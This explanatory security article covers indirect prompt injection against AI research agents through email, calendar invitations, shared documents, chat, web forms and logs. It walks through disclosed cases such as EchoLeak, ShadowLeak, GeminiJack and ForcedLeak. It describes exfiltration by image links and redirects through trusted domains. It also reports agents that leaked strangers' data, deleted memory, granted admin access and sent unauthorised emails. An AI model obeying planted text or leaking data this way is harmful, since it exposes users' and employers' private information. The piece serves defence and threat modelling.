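# Indirect prompt injection through email and collaboration tools against AI research agents

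## Research agents, and how embedded instructions differ from direct ones

An AI research agent takes an open question, plans a search, reads many sources over several rounds and writes a report. Some agents read only the public web, while others also read private material through connectors, which let the agent read from, and sometimes write to, services such as Gmail, Google Drive, Slack or Teams. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, for example, describes apps that can find a file, summarise a document or look up a message, some of which can also act in the connected service.

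Anyone who has an email address can send text to its mailbox, which exposes an agent that reads the mailbox to prompt injection. In this attack, someone inserts instructions into the text a language model works from, so that the model follows them instead of what its developer or user wanted. In the indirect, or embedded, form, an outsider puts the instructions in content, such as an ordinary email, that the agent later reads for an honest user. The sender needs no password or access to the agent. If the attack works, the agent may pass private data to the sender or write a report that serves the sender's interests.

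### How a research agent works

Researcher, an agent in Microsoft's Copilot, is a well-documented example. Microsoft describes it as drawing on the web and, at work, on the files, emails, meetings and chats that the user can open. *Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Anand, 2025) describes its method in three phases. The agent first turns the request into a plan, sometimes after asking the user to clarify. It then works in rounds. In each round it reasons about which subtask to take up and what is missing, retrieves material from documents, emails, messages, calendar, meeting transcripts or the web, and reviews what it found, keeping the relevant parts on a "scratch pad". It stops at round m, when the new insight from that round, ΔIₘ, is below a small threshold ε. Finally, it writes the report, with citations.

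In Anand's worked example of the loop, a user asks how a product performed in the fourth quarter compared with the industry. In the first round, the agent retrieves an internal sales report that credits the growth to one feature of the product. In the second round, it searches internal and external messages about that feature and looks up competitors on the web. The agent researches the feature because of the retrieved report, although the user never asked about it.

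A research agent is designed to let what it reads shape what it searches for next, which makes it more exposed than a chatbot that summarises a single page. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat this feedback as a separate trust boundary, alongside the more obvious one between the agent and the web. They say an agent may retrieve tens to hundreds of times in one session. A planted text therefore has many chances to get in, and once in, it can influence later searches as well as the final wording.

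Email makes up a large part of what research agents read. In Anand's evaluation on about 1,000 queries, 55.4% of answers cited an email, 58.5% cited a web page and 61.5% cited an internal document. Microsoft ran these early trials itself and focused on questions that needed several sources, so everyday use may differ.

Products differ in how much the user controls. In OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can edit the proposed plan before the work begins and interrupt it at any time, and the agent uses only the read actions of connected apps. These are sensible limits, but the user approves the plan before the agent has read anything from outside, so what the agent reads later can still redirect the search.

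### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. Everything the model works from at a given moment, its context, has to fit into that sequence. OpenAI (2025) published the exact layout for its gpt-oss models, called Harmony. Software turns the developer's instructions, the user's question, the model's own reasoning and the results of its tools into messages and joins them end to end. Reserved tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a short header gives the message's role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool.

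In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the model produces a call to a weather function. The software runs the function, appends the result as a tool message, and feeds the whole sequence back to the model, which continues from the end. When a research agent fetches an email, the software appends the email in the same way, so a stranger's words appear after the developer's rules in the same sequence.

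Harmony ranks the roles in the order system, developer, user, assistant and tool, so when instructions conflict, the model should give text from a tool the lowest priority. But the model applies this ranking only because it learned to, and the format includes no separate mechanism to enforce it. The ranking is also coarse, because one tool message can hold twenty emails, one from the finance director and nineteen from strangers, and its header records only which tool fetched them.

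The software developer Simon Willison writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that models are "incapable of considering the source of the tokens" once processing starts. That is a little too strong for Harmony, since the role markers are in the input and the model can use them. But a label on a message is still just more input for the model to weigh, and nothing guarantees that it will outweigh a persuasive email.

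### Who writes the text and who is harmed

Direct injection, in which the attacker is the application's user, came first. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied such attacks on applications built on GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model. They examined goal hijacking, which turns an application away from its task, and prompt leaking, which makes it reveal the developer's hidden instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both.

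Three months later, in *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the user is honest and the planted instructions arrive in retrieved content. They tested it on Bing Chat, on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and on their own mock applications, with simulated tools for search, email, an address book and memory. The planted instructions steered the models, and in most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it followed such prompts when they came from a web page. In the mock email application, an incoming message made the assistant forward the planted text to people in the user's address book, so the text spread like a computer worm.

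Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that the attack was possible, but their paper gives no success rates for these demonstrations. The attempts on GitHub Copilot were much less effective inside larger programs.

| | Direct injection | Embedded injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the instructions | The user | An outsider, in an email, invitation, file, chat message or web page |
| Who is harmed | Mainly the developer or provider | The user, the user's employer, and anyone who relies on the output |
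| What the user can see | Everything, having typed it | Often nothing: the text may be invisible, or sit in a source the user never opens |

In the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an everyday example of an embedded instruction. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV to sway the score. The candidate never uses the scoring system directly. The recruiter sees a normal CV and a good score, and the other candidates lose out without learning why.

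People often confuse both kinds of injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce what its safety training forbids. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that many developers now take "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, and conclude that any embarrassing output is the model vendor's problem. This mistake is serious for a company that connects an agent to its mail, because a security test in which staff only type forbidden requests does not check how the agent handles instructions in incoming email.

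### SearchLeak, a case on the border

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which answers questions using an organisation's mail, meetings and files. The attack in Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) started with a link to a genuine Microsoft address, with the attacker's instructions in the part that normally holds a search query. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot treated the instructions as the user's own prompt and ran them at once.

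Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and wrote an answer that included a reference to an image. The browser requested the image while the answer was still arriving, before Microsoft's clean-up step had made the reference harmless. The request went to Bing, which the page's security rules allowed. Bing's servers then contacted the attacker's server, using a web address that contained the subject line of an email.

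Even a subject line can be valuable to an attacker, because one-time login codes often appear there. Varonis also argues that the same route reached calendar entries and any indexed files the victim had permission to open.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official advisory for the flaw (CVE-2026-42824), rates it Critical and records no exploitation. Microsoft had already fixed the service, so customers had nothing to install. The advisory doesn't say which step Microsoft changed. The flaw's numerical severity score is 6.5 out of 10, which The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes to the click that the attack needed. EchoLeak, a 2025 Copilot flaw that needed no click, scored 9.3. Varonis had already used the same kind of link against the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack named Reprompt. According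 to The Next Web, Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, but the same kind of link still worked on the enterprise product.

SearchLeak was direct by place of entry, since the text arrived in the user's input field, but it looks embedded in every other respect. An outsider wrote the text, the user bore the harm, and the user could see only a link and perhaps a moment of odd behaviour. Greshake and colleagues already had a category for this, "user-driven injections". Their example was a person who copies a passage from an attacker's website and pastes it into ChatGPT without noticing everything it contains.

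Authorship matters most when deciding who needs protection, and by that measure SearchLeak is an attack on users. The place where the text enters matters just as much when choosing a defence. A filter that inspects only incoming mail and web pages would have missed the attacker's text. Under a ranking like Harmony's, the text would have carried the user's authority, two ranks above anything a tool retrieves. This particular route can also be closed by letting a link fill in the search box but requiring the user to press the button. Anyone assessing an agent should therefore ask which outsiders can put text into the user's field, as well as which can put text into the sources.

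### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Willison, who did much to spread it, took it from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website lets visitors look up a supplier by name, and builds each query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and perhaps read or alter the whole database.

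Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, the database engine fixes the command's structure, and the visitor's text fills the blank as a value. The engine cannot interpret anything in that text as an instruction.

Prompt injection and SQL injection share a cause, since in both a program joins trusted and untrusted text. David C objects that the comparison misleads people about the cure. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a parameterised query can keep them separate. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can scan for suspicious passages, train the model to rank instructions above anything in the data, or mark which passages are data. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology inherently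 lacks. They can make a successful attack less likely, but he thinks it "very possible" that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection.

A second difficulty is that a research agent must understand what emails mean to be useful, and business email is full of requests and directions. For example, a supplier might write that the attached price list replaces the old one and that questions about delivery should go to a colleague. An agent that uses the new list and looks up the colleague's messages is doing its job. A hostile email can have the same grammar, so telling the two apart depends on who is asking, what they are asking for, and whether the user would agree.

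David C prefers to see the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged component that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can fix the classical kind of confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He says designers should therefore assume that the model will sometimes act on the wrong text, and should use ordinary code to limit what it can then do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, the task may be a poor fit for a language model.

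A system can still build a separation around the model by keeping untrusted content away from the component that chooses the actions. This is closer to the parameterised query than anything done inside a single prompt. However, it takes away some of the agent's freedom to follow up on what it reads, and that freedom is much of what makes a research agent useful.

David C urges quick action because he fears prompt injection will follow the same pattern as SQL injection as companies build generative AI into most of their applications. Attackers knew how to use SQL injection in the 1990s. By the time it peaked around 2010, many websites relied on SQL and few of them had defences. It took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

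### Three conditions for theft, two for corruption

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple test of whether an embedded instruction could steal data. It has three conditions:

- The agent has access to private data.
- The agent reads untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or developer could have written.
- The agent has an exit channel, which is any action or output that can carry data outside, such as a web request, an image link or a sent message.

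This kind of theft works only if the agent can access private data, reads untrusted content and has a way to send data out. In SearchLeak, the mailbox held the private data, the text in the link was the untrusted content, and the image request sent the data out.

A connected mailbox meets the first two conditions by itself, since it holds the user's confidential mail and accepts mail from strangers. The ability to open web pages can supply the third, even for a read-only agent, because opening a page sends a request to the page's server, and the address in that request can contain data. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that read operations could carry information to an attacker. A rule against write actions in connected apps, like the one in OpenAI's deep research, prevents a good deal of damage but does not stop data from leaving through web requests.

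The conditions make an attack possible, but the model must also follow the attacker's instructions. Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker can "easily" make this happen. Models differ, so "easily" may not apply to every model, but he lists fourteen cases he had seen between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Such a fix removes the third condition, but the model is still as easy to confuse as before. It also depends on one vendor controlling the whole product. When a company assembles its own agent from separate connectors, each supplier may have secured its own part without anyone checking the combination.

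An attacker can corrupt the agent's output if the agent reads outside text and someone relies on what it writes. Unlike data theft, this requires no access to secrets and no channel for sending data out, because the false or slanted report reaches its victim by the normal route. Greshake and colleagues included manipulated summaries of emails and documents among their threats, and got Bing Chat to give wrong summaries of search results. Vendors usually stop theft by blocking outbound channels, but that does not protect against corrupted output.

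An attacker may not need instructions. Luo and colleagues ran 3,520 research sessions in an offline sandbox to compare several ways of promoting an attacker's chosen target. Prompt injection had almost no effect, but planted material that introduced a fictitious evaluation metric, without giving any instructions, made the target the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports. Tools that detect injected instructions failed against this method because the material contained none.

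Those percentages come from one simulated setting that used web content and comparison questions, so they should not be applied to a mailbox. The experiment measured recommendations, so the weak result for prompt injection does not show that data theft would fail. But the mechanism, in which the whole report adopts one source's standard of comparison, could work just as well through a supplier's brochure attached to an email. Readers would struggle to spot it because, as Luo and colleagues point out, a long report can surround one polluted conclusion with dozens of correct citations.

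### An example agent

The supplier agent is an invented research agent used by the purchasing team at a mid-sized manufacturer. Every Friday it reads the team's mailbox, calendar, shared drive and team chat, opens web pages about the firms it finds there, and saves a weekly supplier report to the drive. The report covers late deliveries, price changes and contracts due for renewal, and recommends which suppliers to buy from. On Monday the purchasing manager places orders based on the report.

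The agent meets all three conditions for data theft. It can see rival quotes and contract terms that any supplier would like to have, it reads what suppliers send, and its web requests can carry data out. A supplier who only wants a better place in the recommendations doesn't need the agent to have confidential data or a way to send it out.

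## Listing who can write into what the agent reads

The first step in securing the supplier agent, or any research agent with connectors, is to list its sources. Each entry should include who can add text to the source, whether the user would see that text, and when the agent will fetch it. An administrator can find most of this in the sharing settings and the connector's documentation, without judging how easily the model can be fooled.

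A list with one line per service is too coarse, because an agent may read several fields in each service, and different people may be able to write in each field. A calendar event has a title, a description and a guest list, and a document has a file name and perhaps comments as well as its text. Radware's *ShadowLeak*, which describes how one email made ChatGPT's deep research agent leak data from an inbox, lists other places that could hold hostile text, including file metadata, meeting notes in Teams, customer records in HubSpot and issue descriptions on GitHub. Radware tested only Gmail, so the rest of its list is inference, but other researchers have demonstrated attacks through invitations, shared documents, chat messages and customer records.

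### Email

Rejecting unknown senders keeps only some outside text out of a mailbox, because colleagues forward outside mail, quote it in replies and pass on attachments. For example, a message from the finance director may contain paragraphs written by a stranger.

The recipient may not see all of an email's text. Radware explains that formatting can make words tiny, or white on a white background, but the agent still reads them like any others.

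The agent fetches a message when a task makes it relevant, which may be minutes or months after the message arrived. It can also fetch mail that reached the inbox before the company connected the agent.

### Calendar invitations

A stranger can send a calendar invitation as easily as an email, and it may appear in the calendar before anyone accepts it. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, expect most people to keep the default. They also point out that earlier contact can make a sender "known", so the known-senders setting would probably let in invitations from a company's existing suppliers.

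The three researchers attacked their own accounts on Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. In most of their demonstrations, the planted text was in the title of a calendar event. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant fetched the titles, and the text entered its context. Often nothing happened until the user's next message, which could be just a thank-you. The assistant then deleted an event, opened a window in the user's home, or started a Zoom video stream. In another demonstration, it sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server by opening a web address that contained them.

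The paper sets out 14 scenarios in five classes. Planted text can corrupt the current conversation, corrupt the assistant's long-term memory, misuse the tool that fetched it, call a different tool, or launch another app on the phone. Not all 14 were new demonstrations, because the disinformation scenario relies on an earlier blog post and the paper describes a self-spreading email worm only as something attackers could build.

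Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario with a method adapted from a car-security standard. The impact rating is the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. The likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. By their criteria, stealing a user's emails gets 3 for equipment (a laptop is enough), 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for prior knowledge (the attacker needs the victim's address), 3 for preparation time and 2 for user interaction. The average is 2.5, and anything from 2.4 up is "very likely". Combined with a critical impact on privacy, that makes the risk critical.

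On this scale, four scenarios rate as critical, two as very high, four as high, three as medium and one as low. The paper's headline figure is that 73% of the threats rate high or above. Ten of the 14 scenarios do, which is 71%. The figure reaches 73% only if the video-streaming attack, demonstrated through both an invitation and an email, counts twice.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements about a private person with a smart home. The ratings relevant to a company's research agent are those for theft of emails (critical) and theft of meeting details (very high).

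The user may not notice the invitation. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* reports that the interface displayed only five events, with the rest behind a "Show more" button, but Gemini read the hidden events too.

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Before they published, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. The researchers estimate that a somewhat different set of defences would reduce every risk to medium or lower. They assume, but did not test, that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of GPUs and months of work.

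A vendor's fix for one calendar attack is no reason to take the calendar off the list, because other attacks can follow. Hackread's *Google Gemini AI Tricked Into Leaking Calendar Data via Meeting Invites* describes a later one by the security company Miggo, in which an invitation made Gemini copy private data into a new meeting while telling the user only that a time slot was free. According to Security Affairs, Or Yair, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, also later got past Google's defences through WhatsApp notifications.

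### Shared documents and their comments

In December 2025 the company Noma Security disclosed GeminiJack, a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for large organisations. According to Noma's report, quoted in Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, the planted text could arrive in a shared Google Doc, a calendar invitation or an email. Noma told SecurityWeek that an attacker could share a document about budgets without triggering a notification (*Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*). The document would then sit unread until an employee asked Gemini about budgets.

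At that point Gemini retrieved the document along with the genuine ones and followed the instructions in it. It searched the organisation's data for sensitive terms and put the results into the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser loaded the image, it sent the data to the attacker's server. The employee never opened the document and still got the budget information.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* explains that one document could affect many people because administrators choose in advance which sources Gemini Enterprise can search, and every later query can draw on all of them. The fix changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval and indexing systems, and Google completely separated a related product, Vertex AI Search, from Gemini Enterprise. Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's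 description was accurate and that it had mitigated the flaw. The two outlets disagree on whether Noma reported the flaw in May or June 2025, but in either case the flaw remained for months after the report.

For a shared drive, the list should include files that outsiders own and have shared with a staff member, if the connector can search them. Comments need their own line because someone with comment-only access can still add text. Not all connectors fetch comments. A simple check is to put an unusual but harmless word in a comment and ask the agent to find it.

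### Chat channels

Slack AI, which answers questions from an organisation's Slack messages, provides an early example. In August 2024 PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed how a workspace member could steal a secret from a private channel they could not open. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted instructions for Slack AI there. A colleague then asked Slack AI for an API key (a password that programs use) stored in the colleague's own private channel. Slack AI searched both channels and followed the attacker's instructions. Its answer contained a disguised link with the key in its address, and clicking the link would send the key to the attacker.

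The victim had little chance of spotting the attacker's message because Slack AI's answer cited only the private channel and the message did not appear on the first page of search results. In PromptArmor's second demonstration, which produced a phishing link, the answer did cite the attacker's channel, so Slack AI's citations were wrong only some of the time.

Slack at first found the evidence insufficient. It replied that members can search and view all public channels, whether or not they have joined them, and called this "intended behavior". That rule is reasonable for people, who can ignore a strange message in an unfamiliar channel, but it also let any member put text into the answers Slack AI gave any other member. Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor's post, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

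On 14 August, the day PromptArmor first reported the flaw, Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files and Google Drive documents. PromptArmor had finished testing by then, but thought it highly likely that the attack would also work through a PDF from outside if an unsuspecting employee uploaded it, in which case the attacker would not need a Slack account. A source list made on 13 August would have been out of date the next day, even if the customer had changed nothing, so someone has to check the list whenever the vendor changes what the product reads. Slack administrators could switch off the use of files.

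### Tickets, forms and logs

Many business databases that look internal hold text that the public typed into a form. ForcedLeak, another flaw that Noma found, affected Agentforce, a platform for building agents on top of Salesforce's customer records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, the planted text entered through Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns submissions from a company's website form into customer records. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* describes the trigger as an employee's normal question about that record. The agent treated the planted text as part of its job, which could expose other customer data.

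The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.4 out of 10 and says it affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. Salesforce restricted the web addresses its agents could contact to a trusted list and secured an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. These measures blocked agents from sending data to untrusted addresses, but the form still accepted text from anyone.

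Records that only machines write can still contain text from outsiders. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes an attack through a server log. When a browser requests a page, it sends a short description of itself, which the server copies into its log. The sender can put any text in that description, and Gemini Cloud Assist read it when summarising the log for an administrator. Anyone listing a database or log as a source should identify who can fill each free-text field.

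### Whose requests count

A company can adopt a blunt rule that nothing in an email is an instruction to the agent. This rule is harder to maintain in team chat, because the people who write there may also direct the agent. Suppose a buyer posts in the purchasing channel that a certain firm has gone into administration and should be left out of this week's report. The team would probably want the agent to comply. But a guest from a competing supplier might post the same sentence in a shared channel, or an intruder might post it from the buyer's account, and the agent couldn't distinguish the three cases by the wording alone.

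The laboratory study *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) shows how badly agents can handle this. Its six agents had their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. They ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner who had set it up and controlled it. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

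The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that did not look harmful. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, with senders and subjects, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that person. Another declined a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, but released the number, along with bank and medical details, when the same person asked for the whole email.

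A researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the user ID was different and refused. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and followed instructions to delete its own memory files and hand over administrative access. Giving the agent the owner's permanent user ID would partly solve this on Discord, but wouldn't help if an attacker had taken over the owner's account.

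In the case closest to embedded injection, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write rules for its Discord server, and the agent saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document. After later edits, the agent removed people from the server, tried to get other agents to shut down, and sent emails without permission. It also shared the link with another agent unprompted. Checking the document when the agent first saved the link would have found nothing wrong, so the list should record who can edit a source as well as who wrote it.

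Shapira and colleagues also describe five failed attempts. An agent rejected instructions hidden in encoded text, in an image and in fake system commands. Two other agents dismissed an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and to have been locked out by an impostor. They were right to dismiss it, but they checked the claim by asking the owner's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the story had been true.

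Because the study tested only whether such failures occur, it gives no failure rates, and its agents had far more freedom than most companies would allow. Many of the attacks were plain requests from a person talking to the agent. A research agent that only reads a channel has less reason to take a stranger's post as a request, so these results apply most directly to agents that anyone in a channel can address.

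Shapira and colleagues write that the agents lack a "stakeholder model", a reliable picture of whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else, and in practice tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or coercive. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* by comparing OpenClaw and related agents with an operating system. They find that the email and Slack connectors lack per-channel authentication, and that a document's content carries the same authority as the user's instruction.

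In the purchasing channel, the buyer's message and the guest's message arrive through the same tool with the same rank, so a ranking of roles like Harmony's doesn't separate them. The safest policy is for the agent to take instructions only from its authenticated user, in its own interface, and to treat every chat message as information. The buyer then has to tell the agent separately about the insolvent firm, which is a small nuisance for the team.

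### The supplier agent's list

The table lists who can write into what the supplier agent reads. The entries are based on two assumptions: two suppliers have guest accounts in the team chat, and a form on the manufacturer's website feeds a spreadsheet of prospective suppliers on the shared drive.

| Source | Who can add text | Would the team see it? | When the agent fetches it |
|---|---|---|---|
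| Team mailbox | Anyone with the address, including through mail that colleagues forward | Partly; formatting can hide text, and few people read every attachment | Every Friday |
| Calendar | Anyone whose invitations the settings accept, which probably includes current suppliers | Perhaps the title, rarely the full description | Every Friday |
| Files on the shared drive | Staff, outsiders with editing or commenting rights, and the authors of any file that staff save there | Only if someone opens the file and its comments | Every Friday, when a file matches a search |
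| Spreadsheet of prospective suppliers | Anyone who fills in the web form | Only if someone reads the row | When the agent looks for alternative suppliers |
| Earlier supplier reports | The agent, which may repeat text from any other source | Yes, but it looks like the team's own work | When the agent compares this week with previous weeks |
| Team chat | Staff, the two suppliers' guests, and anyone who controls one of their accounts | Yes in busy channels, probably not in old or obscure ones | Every Friday |
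| Web pages about suppliers | Each site's owner, and anyone who can post there | Only if someone follows the citation | During research, after a firm's name turns up elsewhere |

The supplier agent's fixed schedule makes an attack easier. In the Slack AI and GeminiJack cases, the planted text had to match a question that an employee happened to ask. The supplier agent reads the same sources every Friday for the same purpose, so a supplier can be fairly sure that a message about prices or deliveries will be in the agent's context by the end of the week.

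Content in one source can also affect what the agent reads in another. A firm's name in an email can lead the agent to web pages that an attacker may have prepared. The agent can then copy a sentence from one of those pages into its report, save the report to the drive, and read it again a week later. By then the sentence appears under the agent's name, and the team would have to follow the report's citations to find out who wrote it.

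The team can narrow a few entries immediately by setting the calendar to add events only after someone responds to the invitation, moving the two suppliers' guests into a channel the agent does not read, and storing the web-form spreadsheet outside the folders the agent searches. The mailbox has to stay open to strangers because the team uses it to hear from suppliers.

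## Tracing how private data can leave

The list of sources shows who could put instructions in front of the supplier agent. The next task is to list its exit channels. Each entry should record what data the channel could carry, who can choose its destination, and whose computer sends it, because that computer determines whether the manufacturer's own security tools could detect a leak.

Many of the ways private data can leave involve web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. If an agent requested an address containing a supplier's confidential quote, the site's owner could read the quote in the log, whatever the page contained.

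Three disclosures from 2025 and 2026 show how private data can leak from commercial products. All three attacks began with an email from an outsider, but the data left by different routes.

### EchoLeak: an image in the answer

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was the first known zero-click AI flaw, meaning that the victim only had to use Copilot as usual. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, reported it to Microsoft, and published the details on 11 June, after Microsoft had addressed it.

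The attacker's instructions arrived in an email. When the user later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed the instructions. It put private data into the address of an image and included the image in its answer. The user's app then automatically requested the image, sending the data as part of the request.

That request got past an allowlist, or list of approved sites, that should have blocked it, because the image's address belonged to Microsoft Teams, which was on the list. Radware explains that the Teams address then forwarded everything, including the private data, to the attacker's server. An allowlist controls only which site receives the first request, so anyone who approves a site also needs to know whether it forwards requests to other sites.

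Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that an attacker could extract any data in Copilot's context. Aim called this an "LLM scope violation" because the model leaked information beyond the context it was meant for. How much could leak therefore depended on what Copilot had already retrieved. A research agent that retrieves data over many rounds could expose far more.

Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an older attack. In the older attack, as in the Slack AI case, the data left when the user clicked a link. If the data leaves through an image instead, the user doesn't have to click anything.

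### ShadowLeak: a request from OpenAI's servers

Three months later, Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, a leak that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail and let it use the web. The leak did not depend on anything appearing on the user's screen.

In Radware's demonstration, the mailbox contained a genuine HR email with an employee's name and address, and an email from the attacker with hidden instructions. The user asked the agent to research that day's emails about a new employee. The agent read both emails, put the employee's details into a web address on the attacker's server, and opened it. The agent did not ask the user to confirm, and the user saw no sign of the request. OpenAI's servers ran the browsing tool, so the data went straight from OpenAI to the attacker.

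Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests of the final version of its attack, but does not give the number of tests. In a separate advisory, it reports that a simpler version succeeded about half the time. The 100% figure shows that a determined attacker could make the leak reliable against this agent in mid-2025, but not how often an ordinary malicious email would have worked.

Radware reported the flaw through the bug-reporting service Bugcrowd on 18 June 2025, and Bugcrowd passed it to OpenAI the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

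After the fix, ChatGPT could still send private data out from OpenAI's servers through another zero-click flaw, ZombieAgent, which Radware (2026) announced in January. Attackers could also use ZombieAgent to alter the agent's long-term memory, and Radware warned that the attack could spread within an organisation like a worm.

OpenAI has since described a safeguard called Safe Url in *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*. It is designed to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. The check covers searches and page visits in Deep Research.

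A check like this can help even after the model has followed a hostile email, because it inspects data before it leaves. However, it has to recognise private information in whatever form the agent sends it, and a user who is asked to confirm may just agree. Careful designs can also have gaps. Willison had admired how Anthropic designed its chatbot Claude's web-fetching tool to prevent such leaks, but he reported in 2026 that Ayush Paul had found a hole in the design.

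### What the company's own controls can see

EchoLeak was a client-side leak, in which the user's own browser or app sends the data. ShadowLeak was a service-side leak, in which the AI provider's servers send it.

Most corporate defences monitor the company's own computers and network. A secure web gateway filters outgoing web traffic, endpoint monitoring tracks the programs on staff laptops, and browser policies limit what a page can load. Any of these might stop or record a client-side leak, although EchoLeak's use of a trusted Teams address shows how an attacker can get past them.

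In ShadowLeak, the user's laptop communicated only with ChatGPT, and the request to the attacker's server came from OpenAI's infrastructure. Blocking the attacker's site on the network of the user's company would not have stopped the leak, because the request never passed through that network. Radware points out that the company would also have no evidence at its network boundary to examine afterwards.

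Service-side leaks can also give an attacker a wider choice of destinations. OpenAI made client-side leaks harder by limiting the sites from which ChatGPT could display images. Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the Deep Research agent could open directly, so the attacker could send the data anywhere.

When data leaves from the provider's servers, the customer depends on the provider to restrict where it can go and to keep records. Before connecting a mailbox, an administrator should ask which of the agent's tools contact outside servers and whether the customer can see those requests. A company that runs the agent on its own servers has more control because it can restrict and monitor the network that carries the agent's web requests.

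### ReLeak: three more exits from Copilot

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), from Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), the same team had found EchoLeak while it was part of Aim Security, which Cato Networks bought in September 2025.

All three leaks started like EchoLeak. An outsider sent an email that the recipient left unread. When the recipient asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions, despite Microsoft's safeguards against prompt injection. It then gathered confidential material that the recipient had permission to see. Tighter file permissions could have reduced what Copilot found, but they would not have stopped it from sending the rest outside.

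The first leak again used an image. Microsoft's rules for the browser restricted where images could come from, so the browser requested the image from Bing, a trusted Microsoft service. Bing then sent its own request to the attacker's server, with the confidential information in the address. Tamilselvan (2026) explains in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft* that the browser's rules covered only the browser's request, not Bing's. The leak therefore began on the client side and finished on the service side, and a company watching its own traffic would have seen only a request to Microsoft.

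SearchLeak also used Bing to pass data on. Microsoft fixed that flaw before Cato reported its first ReLeak finding in late July. The two attacks affected different parts of Copilot, but ReLeak suggests that the earlier fix did not stop Bing from forwarding requests for Copilot in general.

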